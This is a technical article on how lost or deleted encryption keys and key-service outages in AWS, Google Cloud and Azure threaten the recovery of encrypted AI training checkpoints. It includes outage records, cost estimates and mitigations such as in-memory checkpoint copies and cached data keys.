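# Key loss, key-service outages and malicious key deletion as threats to AI checkpoint recovery

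## What must survive for an encrypted checkpoint to be readable

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often with whatever else a training run needs to resume. Developers encrypt checkpoints because anyone who copies an unencrypted file has the model. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted file format for model weights, assumes an attacker who has the whole file and any tool they like, but no decryption keys. The format is meant to make it computationally infeasible for this attacker to extract anything meaningful. An owner who has lost the key is in the same position, so the checkpoint is unreadable even if intact copies of the file remain on disks in several cities.

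An encrypted checkpoint is recoverable if it can be read again in time to be useful, which requires both the stored data and a working key. The *CryptoTensors* design assumes that the key service is trustworthy and available. That is reasonable for a paper about file formats, but operators also have to plan for times when the assumption is false. Most documented key failures come from general cloud computing, where companies use the same services to protect disks and databases, rather than from AI training. The same failure mechanisms apply to checkpoints protected by those services, but their effects on a training run are mostly inferred.

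### What a checkpoint holds, and who needs it back

The weights are enough to run a model but not to resume training it. Most large runs use an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps running statistics for every weight, and a restart needs those too. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the checkpoint of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights into 25 GB of weights, 148 GB of optimizer state, and about 80 MB of settings, random-number seeds and similar records, spread over 204 files. A restart also needs a record of how far the run had got through its data. In reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), restoring a failed learner (the process that updates the weights) takes both its training state and its position in the data.

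Large training runs routinely read checkpoints back because hardware often fails. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first job failure would come in under half an hour even if each network link ran for five years on average before failing (43,800 hours divided by 100,000 links is about 0.44 hours).

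Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives detailed figures for a smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, which trained a model with 102 billion parameters. For most of the 55 days measured, the run saved a checkpoint of roughly 1.3 TB about every 2.2 hours. It terminated abnormally 23 times, losing an average of 0.98 hours of training each time. Loading the checkpoint and training data at a restart took another 33 minutes on average, so each crash set the run back by about an hour and a half. The delay was that short only because the last checkpoint was readable, and if the checkpoints had been encrypted, every restart would also have depended on a key.

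Checkpoints may also be read much later for other purposes. Maurya and colleagues mention rolling a run back after a sudden jump in its error, investigating a training trajectory that went wrong, and explaining how a model evolved. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB over the 55 days, mostly from accumulated checkpoints. A live run needs its newest checkpoint within minutes, but an archived checkpoint may go unused for years, and its key has to last until someone needs it.

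### One checkpoint, written and read

Cloud storage services usually protect data with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the checkpoint and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. A networked key management service (KMS) holds the wrapping key and uses it on behalf of authorized callers. The KMS normally keeps the wrapping key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them in plain form.

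Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents the exchange between its object store, S3, and its key service. When a training job uploads a checkpoint file, AWS goes through these steps:

1. S3 asks the KMS for a data key under the wrapping key that the customer has chosen.
2. The KMS generates a data key, encrypts it under the wrapping key, and returns both the plain and the encrypted version.
3. S3 encrypts the file with the plain data key, then removes that plain key from memory as soon as it can.
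4. S3 stores the encrypted data key as metadata beside the encrypted file.

To read the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, which decrypts it with the same wrapping key and returns the plain data key. S3 then decrypts the file and discards the plain key.

The design is efficient because only a short key travels to the KMS, while the terabyte checkpoint stays where it is. But the customer does not hold the wrapping key, which is needed to open the checkpoint. Wrapping keys that AWS generates cannot leave the service, and AWS designed it so that even its own employees cannot retrieve them in plain form. An operator who has both the encrypted file and the encrypted data key still cannot decrypt the checkpoint without the KMS.

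Other keys protect the wrapping key. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes a hierarchy in which an HSM key for each location encrypts the customer's wrapping key, a master key for the service encrypts the result, and two more layers of master keys in an internal Google system protect the service's master key. Each server of the key service must fetch the service's master key before it can start. Customers' checkpoints depend on all of these layers, although customers cannot manage them.

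### Everything a later read depends on

A read months after the write needs all of the following at the same moment.

- The stored data, which for a resumable checkpoint means every shard of weights and optimizer state and the small files as well.
- The encrypted data key. S3 keeps it with the object automatically. A developer who encrypts files in their own software has to make sure that every copy of the file carries it along.
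- The wrapping key, in the right version. Rotating a key creates a new version with new key material, and Google Cloud leaves the older versions in place so that its storage service can still decrypt existing objects. A long run can therefore leave checkpoints under several versions of what looks like one key. The ciphertext carries a record of which version encrypted it, as Google Cloud's *Key version states* explains, so nobody has to guess, but that version must still exist and be enabled.
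- Permission to use the key. On S3, AWS requires one permission to generate data keys for an upload and a different one to decrypt for a download. A job could write small files for weeks under an identity that cannot read any of them. Multipart uploads, the usual method for large files, need both permissions, so they would expose the gap for the uploading identity, though not for a separate account that does the restoring.
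- A key service that is reachable and willing to answer. Before it even looks at permissions on the key, Google Cloud checks that the caller's credential is valid, that the project has an active billing account, that the request fits within its quota, and that network access rules allow it. An unpaid bill can thus block a restore as surely as a broken network.
- Any metadata bound to the encryption. AWS lets a caller attach an "encryption context", a set of non-secret labels, and decryption then works only with identical labels. S3 uses the object's own identifier by default and supplies it again at the read. Developers who build their own scheme can trip over this: AWS's *Encryption context* gives the case of a file path used as the label, where renaming or moving the file makes decryption fail.

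The last item is the easiest to overlook when reorganizing an archive, because a checkpoint can be unreadable even when its data and key are both intact.

### Three kinds of key failure

Key failures differ most in whether anyone can undo them.

| Failure | Does the key still exist? | What makes the checkpoint readable again |
|---|---|---|
| The key service is unreachable | Yes | The service or the network path comes back; nobody needs to touch the key |
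| The key is disabled or awaiting deletion | Yes, but a pending deletion has a deadline | An administrator enables the key, or cancels the deletion in time |
| The key is destroyed | No | Nothing, unless usable key material survives somewhere else |

A training job's decryption request fails in the same way whether the key is disabled or awaiting deletion. A key awaiting deletion, however, can be recovered only until its deletion window ends. Cloud providers impose this waiting period of days or weeks between the deletion request and the irreversible step. On Google Cloud, a key version restored during the window comes back disabled, so an administrator must also enable it before it can decrypt anything.

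Destroying the key makes the data permanently unreadable. Doing this on purpose is called crypto-shredding. The only exceptions AWS lists are replicas of multi-Region keys, which share their material with a key elsewhere, and certain asymmetric and message-authentication keys whose material the customer originally imported. The second exception does not help a checkpoint stored in S3, which accepts only symmetric keys for this kind of encryption. If someone deletes only the imported material and leaves the AWS key itself in place, AWS's remedy is to import that material again. Google Cloud may keep traces of destroyed key material in backups for a while, but it uses those backups only for regional disaster recovery and will not restore an individual key from them.

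A deleted key can be hard to distinguish from an outage. Some customers keep the real key outside the standard service, either in their own HSM cluster or in an external key store, where the cloud service forwards each request to a key held elsewhere. AWS warns that if somebody deletes this backing key, the state shown for the cloud key does not change, although every attempt to use it fails. An operator looking at the console would still see an enabled key and might reasonably wait for an outage to pass, even though waiting will not restore the key.

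### Whether a key exists, and whether it works now

A key must still exist (durability) and be usable when needed (availability). Providers design for and make commitments about each separately. AWS runs its key service across at least three separate zones in each region and commits by contract to 99.999% availability, which would allow about five minutes of failure a year, though actual downtime may differ. It also stores multiple encrypted copies of each key in systems designed for 99.999999999% durability.

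Google Cloud says its key service protects durability by checking every hour that all key material is uncorrupted and still decrypts, and by taking a full backup every day. For availability, the service keeps local snapshots of the key database and can answer requests from a snapshot up to two hours old if the main database is slow or down.

Neither number accounts for deletion by someone authorized to delete the key. Eleven nines is the chance that storage hardware and software keep the data they were given, and a valid deletion request is not a storage fault. Replication doesn't protect against deletion either, because AWS copies changes in a key's properties or permissions to every host in the region, including unwanted changes. AWS makes customers who use an external key store responsible for the durability and availability of the external key.

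A key can have either property without the other. A key on a device in a bank vault is durable but not immediately available to restart a job that crashed ten minutes ago. A data key in the memory of a running machine is available immediately but is lost when the machine restarts.

### How a running job can hide a lost key

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* illustrates that second case with an encrypted volume from Elastic Block Store, Amazon's network disk service. When a customer attaches the volume to a virtual machine, AWS uses the wrapping key to decrypt the volume's data key, then places the data key in dedicated hardware that encrypts everything the machine reads or writes. If somebody then makes the wrapping key unusable, the key service starts refusing requests almost at once, but the disk keeps working because its reads and writes involve only the data key. When the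 customer detaches the volume, the hardware drops the data key, and the next attachment fails because AWS can no longer decrypt it.

AWS points out that a production volume can run for months or years without any call to the key service, even though restarting or reattaching it still requires the key. An administrator looking for unused keys could find this one idle and delete it.

Suppose a training run saves its checkpoints to that disk, and somebody destroys the wrapping key in the second week. As long as the disk stays attached, every save still succeeds, and so does a test that reads a checkpoint back. Someone who notices the problem during this time can still copy the data out, but the job shows no sign of it. In the fifth week a machine fails, its replacement cannot attach the disk, and the run loses everything on it. By comparison, an ordinary crash on Lablup's cluster set training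 back about an hour.

Object storage should give an earlier warning. Each new upload to S3 needs a new data key, so if the wrapping key is unusable, the next save would normally fail, within a couple of hours at Lablup's usual interval. The failure may come later if S3 is set to hold an intermediate key for a limited time and derive data keys from it, an option AWS offers to reduce calls to the key service. For network file systems, which many training clusters use, the warning time falls somewhere in between, depending on when their software fetches a data key and how long it keeps it. Operators need to check this for their own system before treating successful saves as evidence that the wrapping key still works.

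### Why more copies of the data do not help

The usual defence against losing data is to keep more copies of it, and against disk failure this works very well. It does nothing about a shared key. Let each of *n* copies fail independently with probability *p*, and let the one wrapping key they all depend on be lost with probability *q*. The chance that the checkpoint is unreadable is then

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

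which can never fall below *q*. With invented figures of 1% for each copy and 0.1% for the key, a single copy gives a risk of about 1.1%. Three copies bring it down to 0.1001%, and a hundred more would leave it at 0.1%.

Ordinary backup features tend to make every copy depend on the same key by default. Snapshots of an encrypted AWS disk are encrypted too, and a new volume created from a snapshot under the same wrapping key even uses the same data key, according to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*. Deleting that wrapping key therefore makes the original, the snapshot and the restored volume all unrecoverable.

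Losing a wrapping key makes every checkpoint encrypted under it unreadable, so a run can't go back to the previous save and lose only a few more hours, as it could if one file were corrupt. For a run like Lablup's, with 523 saves in 55 days, a lost key could make the entire history unreadable. An extra copy of a checkpoint protects against key loss only if it can be decrypted without the lost key. For instance, a second wrapping key can encrypt its own copy of the same data key, which AWS supports in its encryption library.

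## What a key-service outage stops and what it costs a training run

A key-service outage leaves the wrapping key intact, and GPUs that are already computing do not need it. Steps that need the service to create or decrypt a data key fail. How much the outage disrupts a run therefore depends on which of those steps come up before the service returns, and above all on whether a machine fails and forces a restart.

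### Listing the points where a run calls the key service

An operator can build the list by following one run from an empty cluster to a restart after a crash, noting at each step which encrypted item the software opens and whether it already holds the data key for that item. The key service's audit log helps because it records which identity used which key and when. A log from a quiet week may show little besides saves, so the log also needs to cover a cold start and a real restore, which make calls that a steady run never makes.

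For a typical cloud setup the list looks roughly like this:

| Step | What it needs from the key service | During an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on nodes that are already running | Nothing | Continues |
| Reading and writing an encrypted disk that is already attached | Nothing; the server already holds the data key | Continues |
| Starting a node with an encrypted disk, or attaching such a disk | Decryption of the disk's data key | Fails |
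| Mounting an encrypted network file system | Usually decryption of a data key | New mounts fail; existing ones last as long as their software keeps the key |
| Fetching passwords and access tokens from a secret store | Decryption, if a wrapping key protects the store | New fetches fail; a process that has its secrets continues until they expire |
| Writing a new checkpoint object | A new data key | Normally fails, unless the storage service still holds an intermediate key |
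| Reading a checkpoint object after a failure | Decryption of its data key | Normally fails, with the same exception |

During a key-service outage, a job that is already running can keep training but can't save new checkpoints. A job that is restarting may need a new node, a mounted file system, a set of secrets and the checkpoint, and a failure to get any one of these will prevent the restart.

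The list should also include the services that issue credentials, because the key service rejects a caller without a valid one. The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 disrupted one such service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) does not mention KMS, so the outage isn't evidence of a key-service failure. The fault began in the address records of a database that many AWS services depend on. The service that issues temporary credentials returned errors for about an hour and a half that night and again the next morning. Customers had trouble launching virtual machines for 14 hours, while machines that were already running stayed healthy. A training job there could have kept computing but been unable to replace a failed node, even with a working key service.

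Automation made that outage longer for some customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse. When credentials on some cluster nodes expired, Redshift's software began replacing the underlying machines, but the replacements could not launch. AWS finished restoring those clusters more than 25 hours after the original database fault ended. A training cluster could lose working machines in the same way if its controller replaces any node that reports a key or credential error and the replacements cannot start.

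Microsoft had a comparable failure on 2 and 3 February 2026. According to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), customers in several regions may have been unable to deploy or scale virtual machines for nearly five hours. The same fault affected managed identities, which supply the credentials that Azure machines use to call other services.

### The outage record since July 2025

On 20 August 2026 a network fault degraded Google's us-west1 region in Oregon for 2 hours and 22 minutes, from 15:00 to 17:22 UTC. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) traces the fault to scheduled maintenance on fiber-optic cables, which unexpectedly reduced capacity between data centers. Automatic rerouting failed, and the remaining links became congested. Packet loss and delays then affected the internal databases and metadata servers that other services depend on. Google lists its key service, Cloud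 KMS, among more than two dozen affected products, along with object storage, network disks, virtual machines and the service that checks permissions. Other regions kept working.

Google Cloud described elevated latency and error rates, not a complete stop, and gave no error rate for Cloud KMS. Even a low rate could block saves. The 13-billion-weight checkpoint that Maurya and colleagues measured consists of 204 files. If each file needs its own data key and each request fails independently 1% of the time, the chance of completing a save without a retry is 0.99²⁰⁴, or about 13%. Allowing one retry per file would raise it to about 98%. Failures during congestion come in clusters, however, so a retry helps less than this estimate suggests. Google also listed cascading retries in its preliminary report as one of the things that made the outage worse, so a training job should space its retries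 out.

Google's status page notices came too late to inform most decisions about what a run should do during the outage. The first appeared at 09:44 Pacific time, 1 hour and 44 minutes after the start time that Google later established. At 10:13, nine minutes before the outage ended, Google advised moving to another region where feasible.

The earlier Google incident shows that a different type of key would not necessarily have helped. Google Cloud's *Service Health* dashboard lists 1 hour and 58 minutes of elevated errors in the us-east1 region on 18 July 2025 for Cloud KMS, Cloud HSM and Cloud External Key Manager, Google's version of an external key store. It also lists the secret store, the permission service, network disks and virtual machines as affected. *Google Cloud MAJOR* (2025), a copy of Google's incident report, puts the start at 07:50 Pacific time and the duration at up to 1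 hour and 57 minutes. Another copy, in *Google Cloud Outage Check*, gives the trigger as a procedural error during a planned hardware replacement. A customer with an external key store could have had a healthy key on its own premises during those two hours and still have struggled to use it, because requests reach the key through Google's service in the region.

Evidence about Microsoft's key service, Azure Key Vault, is thinner. ByteHR, a company whose human-resources software runs on Azure, relayed Microsoft's confirmation of a Key Vault incident in Southeast Asia on 25 August 2026 in *Azure Key Vault Service Incident* (2026). The incident affected access from 03:13 to 05:01 UTC (1 hour and 48 minutes). ByteHR gives no cause, but the problem probably extended beyond Key Vault. IsDown's *Investigating- Issues in Southeast Asia* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft update from that morning about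 infrastructure trouble affecting connectivity and dependent services in the region. Snowflake (2026), a data-platform company, reported connectivity problems for its customers in the same Azure region from 03:09, four minutes before the Key Vault incident began.

The longest event on record, and the hardest to interpret, began with a power interruption at one data center in Azure's West US region. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) gives a preliminary account of service disruption from 07:58 UTC on 7 February 2026 to 04:24 the next day. A copy of the later review, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026), lists Key Vault among the affected services and extends the whole event to 43 hours and 48 minutes. For Key Vault, Microsoft Azure reports only that customers may have had intermittent failures in authentication or in retrieving secrets. Such failures are less severe than a two-day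 key outage, but they could have made restarts unreliable for much longer than either Google incident did.

Specialist key services also have outages. On 24 April 2026, errors and restarts at Fortanix, which sells key management as a service, affected key management and cryptographic operations in Frankfurt for ten minutes. Fortanix first wrote in *DSM Saas* (2026) that it was testing a suspected cause, then wrote two days after the outage that the service had stayed stable.

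None of these incident reports mentions an AI training run that stalled because it could not reach its keys, so the effect on training has to be inferred from the list of calls. That effect is also hard to attribute to the key service alone. In us-west1, the storage service was failing at the same time as Cloud KMS, so a run that stored its checkpoints there without encryption would have had trouble saving them too.

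Storage outages can also last longer than key outages. Of the eight incidents between February and October 2026 in a Google Cloud (2026) feed, only the August event lists Cloud KMS. Uploads to Google's object storage in us-central1 had errors and delays for 18 hours and 11 minutes over two periods on 8 and 9 October. A power loss at a London facility on 20 October disrupted services for 6 hours and 8 minutes, but Cloud KMS was not listed among them. A training run therefore needs a plan for failed saves, whatever their cause.

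### What AWS owes when its key service fails

AWS's *Key Management Service (KMS) Service Level Agreement* (2022) commits the company to using "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep the service at least 99.999% available each month in each region. That allows about 26 seconds of downtime in a 30-day month. An outage as long as Google's in August 2026 would last more than 300 times that long.

The customer's remedy is a credit against future KMS bills, and unless its agreement with AWS provides otherwise it has no other. The credit is a share of what the customer paid for KMS in that region that month:

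| Monthly availability | Credit |
|---|---|
| From 99.0% up to 99.999% | 10% |
| From 95.0% up to 99.0% | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | 100% |

If every request failed for 142 minutes, uptime for the month would be 99.67% and the credit would be 10%. Reaching the next credit band would take more than 7.2 hours of complete failure. AWS issues a credit only if it exceeds one dollar, so a customer with a $10 KMS bill would get nothing at that rate. The calculation does not include the cost of idle GPUs.

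An outage may also be hard to document for a run that rarely calls the service. AWS measures availability over five-minute intervals, as the share of requests that do not return a 500 or 503 server error. An interval with no requests from the customer counts as fully available. A run that saves every 30 minutes would attempt four or five saves in a 142-minute outage, so if it made no other calls, most of the roughly 28 intervals would count as fully available. The agreement also defines a request as a direct call to KMS, so calls that S3 makes on a customer's behalf may not count. Customers have to claim the credit themselves, with request logs as evidence, by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident.

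The exclusions matter more to a developer choosing where to hold its keys. The commitment doesn't cover failures that result from using a custom key store, whether that store is AWS CloudHSM (a service that provides dedicated HSMs) or an external one. It also doesn't cover outages that customers cause by disabling a key or making it inaccessible. A developer who moves its wrapping keys to a custom store for more control therefore loses the 99.999% commitment for those keys, and needs its own estimate of how often the whole path to the key will fail.

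The record of outages is more useful for planning than the service-level agreement. An operator who plans for 26 seconds of downtime a month will conclude that no save can fail, but Google and Microsoft have each had an outage of about two hours since July 2025. Such outages are rare in any one region. The two Google incidents were 13 months apart and in different regions, so a run confined to one region would have been affected by at most one of them.

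### How often a large cluster needs to restart

A run that keeps training during the outage loses almost nothing if no machine fails. The estimated loss therefore depends most on the cluster's failure rate, and public measurements of that rate are uneven.

Lablup's 2026 figures, from a small cluster, work out to one crash every 57 hours, or one every 29,000 GPU-hours. With only 23 events, that rate could easily be off by a fifth by chance. Meta's Llama 3 figures cover a much larger cluster, but they date from 2024 and are useful mainly as history. Meta did not count exactly the same thing as Lablup, and its figures work out to one interruption about every 51,000 GPU-hours if every GPU was running throughout.

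If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 17 minutes at Lablup's rate and every 30 minutes at Meta's. *MCCL* cites an estimate of about 26 minutes for a cluster of that size, which is between the two but does not come from measured failures. The agreement is encouraging, but proportional scaling is still an assumption. Newer hardware may fail more or less often, and software that can route around a broken node keeps some failures from forcing a restart.

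The example below assumes one failure every two hours, which would correspond to a cluster of about 14,000 GPUs at Lablup's failure rate or 25,000 at Meta's.

### An illustrative cost calculation

Suppose a run uses $125,000 of compute an hour, or 25,000 GPUs at $5 an hour each. It saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and fails at random, once every two hours on average. The key service then goes down for 142 minutes, as in the us-west1 outage, and no save or restart can succeed until it returns. All of these inputs except the outage length are invented. For simplicity, the run saves as soon as the service returns, and reloading a checkpoint takes no time.

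When the first save fails, the operator can either pause the run, keeping its state in memory until the service returns, or let it train on without saving. Write *T* for the length of the outage (2.37 hours), *s* for the interval between saves (0.5 hours) and *λ* for the failure rate (0.5 per hour). The chance of at least one failure during the outage is

P = 1 − e^(−λT) = 1 − e^(−1.18) ≈ 0.69

Take training on first. If a machine fails *t* hours into the outage, the run loses those *t* hours of work, plus whatever it had done between the last good save and the start of the outage, which averages *s*/2 or 15 minutes. It then waits *T* − *t* hours for the service to return. The *t* cancels out. An early failure destroys little work but brings a long wait, and a late one does the reverse, so any failure costs the length of the outage plus about 15 minutes. The expected cost is

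P × (T + s/2) = 0.69 × 2.62 ≈ 1.8 hours, or about $227,000

A pause begins at the first failed save, on average 15 minutes into the outage, and leaves the cluster idle for the remaining *T* − *s*/2 hours. The machines can still fail, before the pause or during it. If one does, the run also loses the half hour of work that it could not save. The expected cost is

(T − s/2) + P × s = 2.12 + 0.69 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5 hours, or about $308,000

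Continuing to train during the outage saves about 0.65 hours, or $81,000, on average compared with pausing. The two policies cost the same if something fails, so the whole saving comes from the 31% of cases in which nothing does. In those cases, the run that continued loses nothing, while the paused run wastes more than two hours.

Therefore, if a paused cluster fails as often as a working one, pausing is never better than continuing to train, however long the outage lasts. The operator does not need to guess its length, which helps because the first public notice in August came late.

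The outage itself accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.8 hours lost. The same cluster would lose the other 0.3 hours in an ordinary 142 minutes, because it averages 1.18 failures in that time and loses 15 minutes of work to each.

With the failure rate changed and everything else left alone, the comparison looks like this:

| Average time between failures | Chance of a failure in the outage | Expected cost of training on | Expected cost of pausing |
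|---|---|---|---|
| 57 hours (Lablup, 504 GPUs) | 4% | 0.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 3.1 hours (Meta, 2024) | 53% | 1.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 2 hours (the example) | 69% | 1.8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 26 minutes (estimate for 100,000 GPUs) | over 99% | 2.6 hours | 2.6 hours |

Pausing training on a small cluster loses two hours to guard against a failure that probably won't happen. A failure is nearly certain on a very large cluster, and whether training pauses hardly matters.

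Pausing can become the better option if idle machines fail less often than busy ones, which is plausible because they run cooler and stopped software cannot crash. In the extreme case where a paused cluster never fails, pausing wastes less compute once busy machines fail more often than about every 1.3 hours. Even at one failure every 26 minutes, it would then save only about 17 minutes of compute. Pausing also looks better if the cluster can meanwhile do other useful work that does not need the memory holding the paused run's state.

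If the training software treats a failed save as a fatal error, which may be its default, the example cluster does worse than under either policy. The job ends at the first failed save, loses the unsaved half hour and cannot restart until the service returns. The total loss is 2.6 hours, or $327,000, every time, even if all the hardware is healthy. Checking how the software handles a failed save is probably the cheapest precaution available. For this cluster, changing the crash to a warning would save about $100,000 on average in an outage of this length.

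In a ten-minute outage like Fortanix's, the example run has an 8% chance of a failure and an expected loss of about two minutes. The gap between pausing and training on is widest for outages of around two and a quarter hours, close to the length of Google's, and then shrinks. If a key service were completely unavailable for 20 hours, Microsoft's preliminary estimate for West US, a failure would be practically certain. The run would then lose about 20.7 hours, or $2.6 million, under either policy. Most of that loss could be avoided only if the run could restart without the key service.

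## Keeping a training run going while the key service is down

A run can restart during a key-service outage if everything it has to read is already in memory or on disks whose data keys are loaded. Engineers can arrange most of this in advance, but nearly every step leaves unencrypted weights or usable keys in more places. The published systems that help here were designed for hardware faults and slow storage, so their value in a key outage is an inference from how they work.

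### Keeping a recent checkpoint where a restart can read it

*Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps the newest checkpoint in the CPU memory of the training machines. The system divides the machines into small groups, for example pairs. Each machine copies its share of the weights and optimizer state from its GPUs into its own CPU memory and sends another copy to its partner. The system measures network traffic during about the first 20 training steps to find gaps, then uses them to send the copies in small chunks. In tests, it saved a checkpoint at every step without slowing training.

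If only the software crashes, every machine reloads its own copy from memory. If a machine fails, its replacement fetches the missing share from the partner. Neither kind of recovery opens an encrypted file, so neither needs the key service. GEMINI falls back to remote storage only if a whole group fails together. With 16 machines in pairs and two simultaneous failures, 8 of the 120 combinations include both machines in a pair, so the run can recover from memory 93.3% of the time. With 3,000 machines, it could do so more than 99.9% of the time.

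Those odds assume that machines fail independently. GEMINI's placement rule pairs machines with consecutive numbers, so if the machines are numbered rack by rack, one failed power supply could shut down both machines in a pair. An operator can avoid this by numbering the machines so that partners sit in different racks.

The memory needed is modest. Lablup's 1.3 TB checkpoint, spread over 63 machines with eight GPUs each, comes to about 21 GB per machine, or 41 GB with the partner's share. The AWS machines with A100 GPUs that Wang and colleagues used each have 1,152 GB of CPU memory. A later system, *FFTrainer* (2025), needs only 19% as much memory as GEMINI for an 8-billion-weight model, because it leaves out redundant state and keeps a single copy.

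*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports recovery times for a version of GEMINI that also prepares spare machines before a failure. Recovering a model on 64 GPUs took 88 seconds, including 53 spent repeating lost work. The example cluster in the cost calculation, with 25,000 GPUs and a failure every two hours, would lose an expected 1.8 hours in a 142-minute outage. It would recover more slowly than 64 GPUs, but even at several minutes per failure it would avoid most of that loss.

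The spare machines matter as much as the copies, because a new machine with an encrypted disk cannot start while the key service is down. Google used both in production for its Gemini language models, which are unrelated to the checkpointing system of the same name. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google kept redundant copies of the model state in memory, recovered from an intact copy after hardware failures, and kept some hardware running as standbys.

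Some failures need no spare. Kim and colleagues built Leto to keep the working state in GPU memory under a separate process, so that a replacement training process on the same machine can take it over. They cite 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a 256-GPU study in which the share was 73%. For the example cluster, the chance of a failure that needs more than an in-place restart during a 142-minute outage would fall from 69% to 60% with ByteDance's share, or to 27% with the other study's. Because these shares differ so much, an operator should measure the share on its own cluster before relying on in-place recovery.

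Copies in CPU memory are unencrypted. The added risk is limited because the same machines already hold unencrypted weights on their GPUs, but an intruder on one machine can now also read its partner's share. Swapping and crash dumps can write memory to disk, so the operator should turn both off or direct them to encrypted disks.

An encrypted disk that is already attached keeps working during the outage, so a restarted process on the same machine can also read recent checkpoints from it. If the machine fails, this copy is lost unless a partner's disk holds the same share.

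### Failures that in-memory copies do not survive

A cluster-wide power loss erases every in-memory copy, as does the end of a job if the scheduler reclaims the machines. A team also can't use in-memory copies to roll back to last week's weights, because GEMINI keeps only recent state in memory and the checkpoint history in remote storage. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, therefore recommends combining in-memory and persistent checkpoints.

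Silent data corruption is harder to notice. A faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, the number enters the weights, and the in-memory copies preserve it. Google expected this to affect Gemini training every week or two. At that rate, the chance of an event during a 142-minute outage would be around 1%.

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) addresses this problem. Large runs usually have several groups of GPUs that perform the same computation on different data. SCOUT periodically gives corresponding GPUs identical inputs, compares their results, and flags any GPU whose result differs from the majority's as suspect. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through only some of their parts, so SCOUT needs a whole cycle of tests to cover their computation. At the end of a clean cycle, it writes GEMINI's latest in-memory checkpoint to storage as a candidate. If the next cycle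 is also clean, the candidate becomes the verified checkpoint, which is therefore between one and two cycles old when it is needed.

SCOUT restores the verified checkpoint after confirmed corruption, and also when a machine is unreachable, because it cannot inspect that machine's share of the latest state. GEMINI on its own would recover from the dead machine's partner. SCOUT's stricter rule instead requires a read from storage, which may need the key service, and dead machines are much more common than silent corruption.

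An operator who wants both protections can put the verified checkpoint on disks that are already attached. SCOUT can write each machine's share along with its partner's, so the surviving disks would still hold a full set if one machine died. Wang tested recovery on only two machines with 16 GPUs, using a small model and faults injected through software, so SCOUT's behavior on a large cluster is uncertain.

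### How long a data key may stay in memory

A checkpoint in object storage can also be read during an outage if a machine still has the checkpoint's data key from an earlier call to the key service. This works only for developers who encrypt files in their own software, because S3 never gives customers the unencrypted data keys it uses. The key also has to be kept outside the training process, which may have crashed, so a small separate program on the machine, here called a key agent, can hold it.

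To cover an outage of length *T*, the key must stay usable for at least *T* after the last successful call to the key service. The outage may begin just before the agent was due to renew the key. If the agent renews every *r* hours, the lifetime *L* therefore has to satisfy

L ≥ T + r

An agent that renews the key only when it expires has *r* = *L*, so it provides no guaranteed cover, however long the lifetime.

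A longer lifetime leaves keys on machines that have left the run. Suppose the agents renew every 15 minutes and the cluster replaces one machine every two hours. In the worst case, the old machines stay powered on and nobody clears their memory.

| Outage to cover | Lifetime needed | Removed machines still holding a usable key, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 22 min (Google, August 2026) | 2 h 37 min | 1 |
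| 20 h 26 min (West US, preliminary account) | 20 h 41 min | 10 |
| 43 h 48 min (West US, later review) | 44 h 3 min | 22 |

The lifetime also limits how long a machine cut off from the key service can keep using its key after an administrator revokes access. A three-hour lifetime would cover both Google outages and the one in Southeast Asia. Covering the West US outage as well would mean that revocation could take almost two days to take effect on a machine that is cut off. In-memory copies can cover that outage without a key, as long as the machines holding them stay up.

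The agent can make revocations take effect sooner than usual by treating a refusal differently from an outage. If the key service denies access, the agent stops using the key at once, so a revocation takes effect at the next renewal, within 15 minutes. If the service times out or reports an overload, the agent keeps the key until it expires. But a refusal may also mean that somebody has disabled the wrapping key by mistake, and the cached copy could then be the only remaining way to decrypt the checkpoint. It is safer for the agent to block ordinary use of the key, alert a person, and erase the key only after a short delay.

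An expiry time on a data key restricts only software that checks it, so an attacker who copies the key out of memory can use it indefinitely on any file it encrypts. Giving each checkpoint its own data key limits the damage from one theft. So does keeping only the newest checkpoint's key, and storing it on a few machines instead of all 3,125 in the example cluster.

### What the writer does when it cannot wrap a key

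Saving has a similar problem, because the key service must wrap each new data key. A developer who encrypts in software can request a few data keys in advance. Each comes with an encrypted copy of itself, so a checkpoint saved under it during the outage is complete and can be read once the service returns. Five spare keys would cover a 142-minute outage with a save every half hour. However, a thief who stole the spare keys could decrypt any checkpoints later saved under them.

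Once the spare keys run out, the writer can queue the checkpoint. *MegaScale* (2024) describes training on more than 10,000 GPUs with a checkpoint writer that would suit this. Each GPU's process takes several seconds to copy its state to the machine's own memory, then resumes training. A background process then moves the copy to shared storage. During an outage, the background process can hold only the newest copy and keep retrying, so that the queue does not fill the memory.

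A queued checkpoint is lost if the machine reboots. Even if the writer has already encrypted it to a local file, the only copy of that file's data key is in memory until the key service wraps it. Scripts that delete old checkpoints should therefore count a save as finished only when the encrypted data key is stored beside the data.

The developer can also wrap the data key with a second wrapping key, set up beforehand in another region. That would probably have worked in August 2026, when the fault in Oregon left Google's other regions running. The checkpoint reaches storage on time and survives the loss of the whole cluster. But anyone who can use either wrapping key can open the checkpoint, so it is only as secure as the less protected key.

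The checkpoint writer can also abandon the save, raise an alarm and let training continue. This exposes no data and disrupts training far less than letting the failed save end the job.

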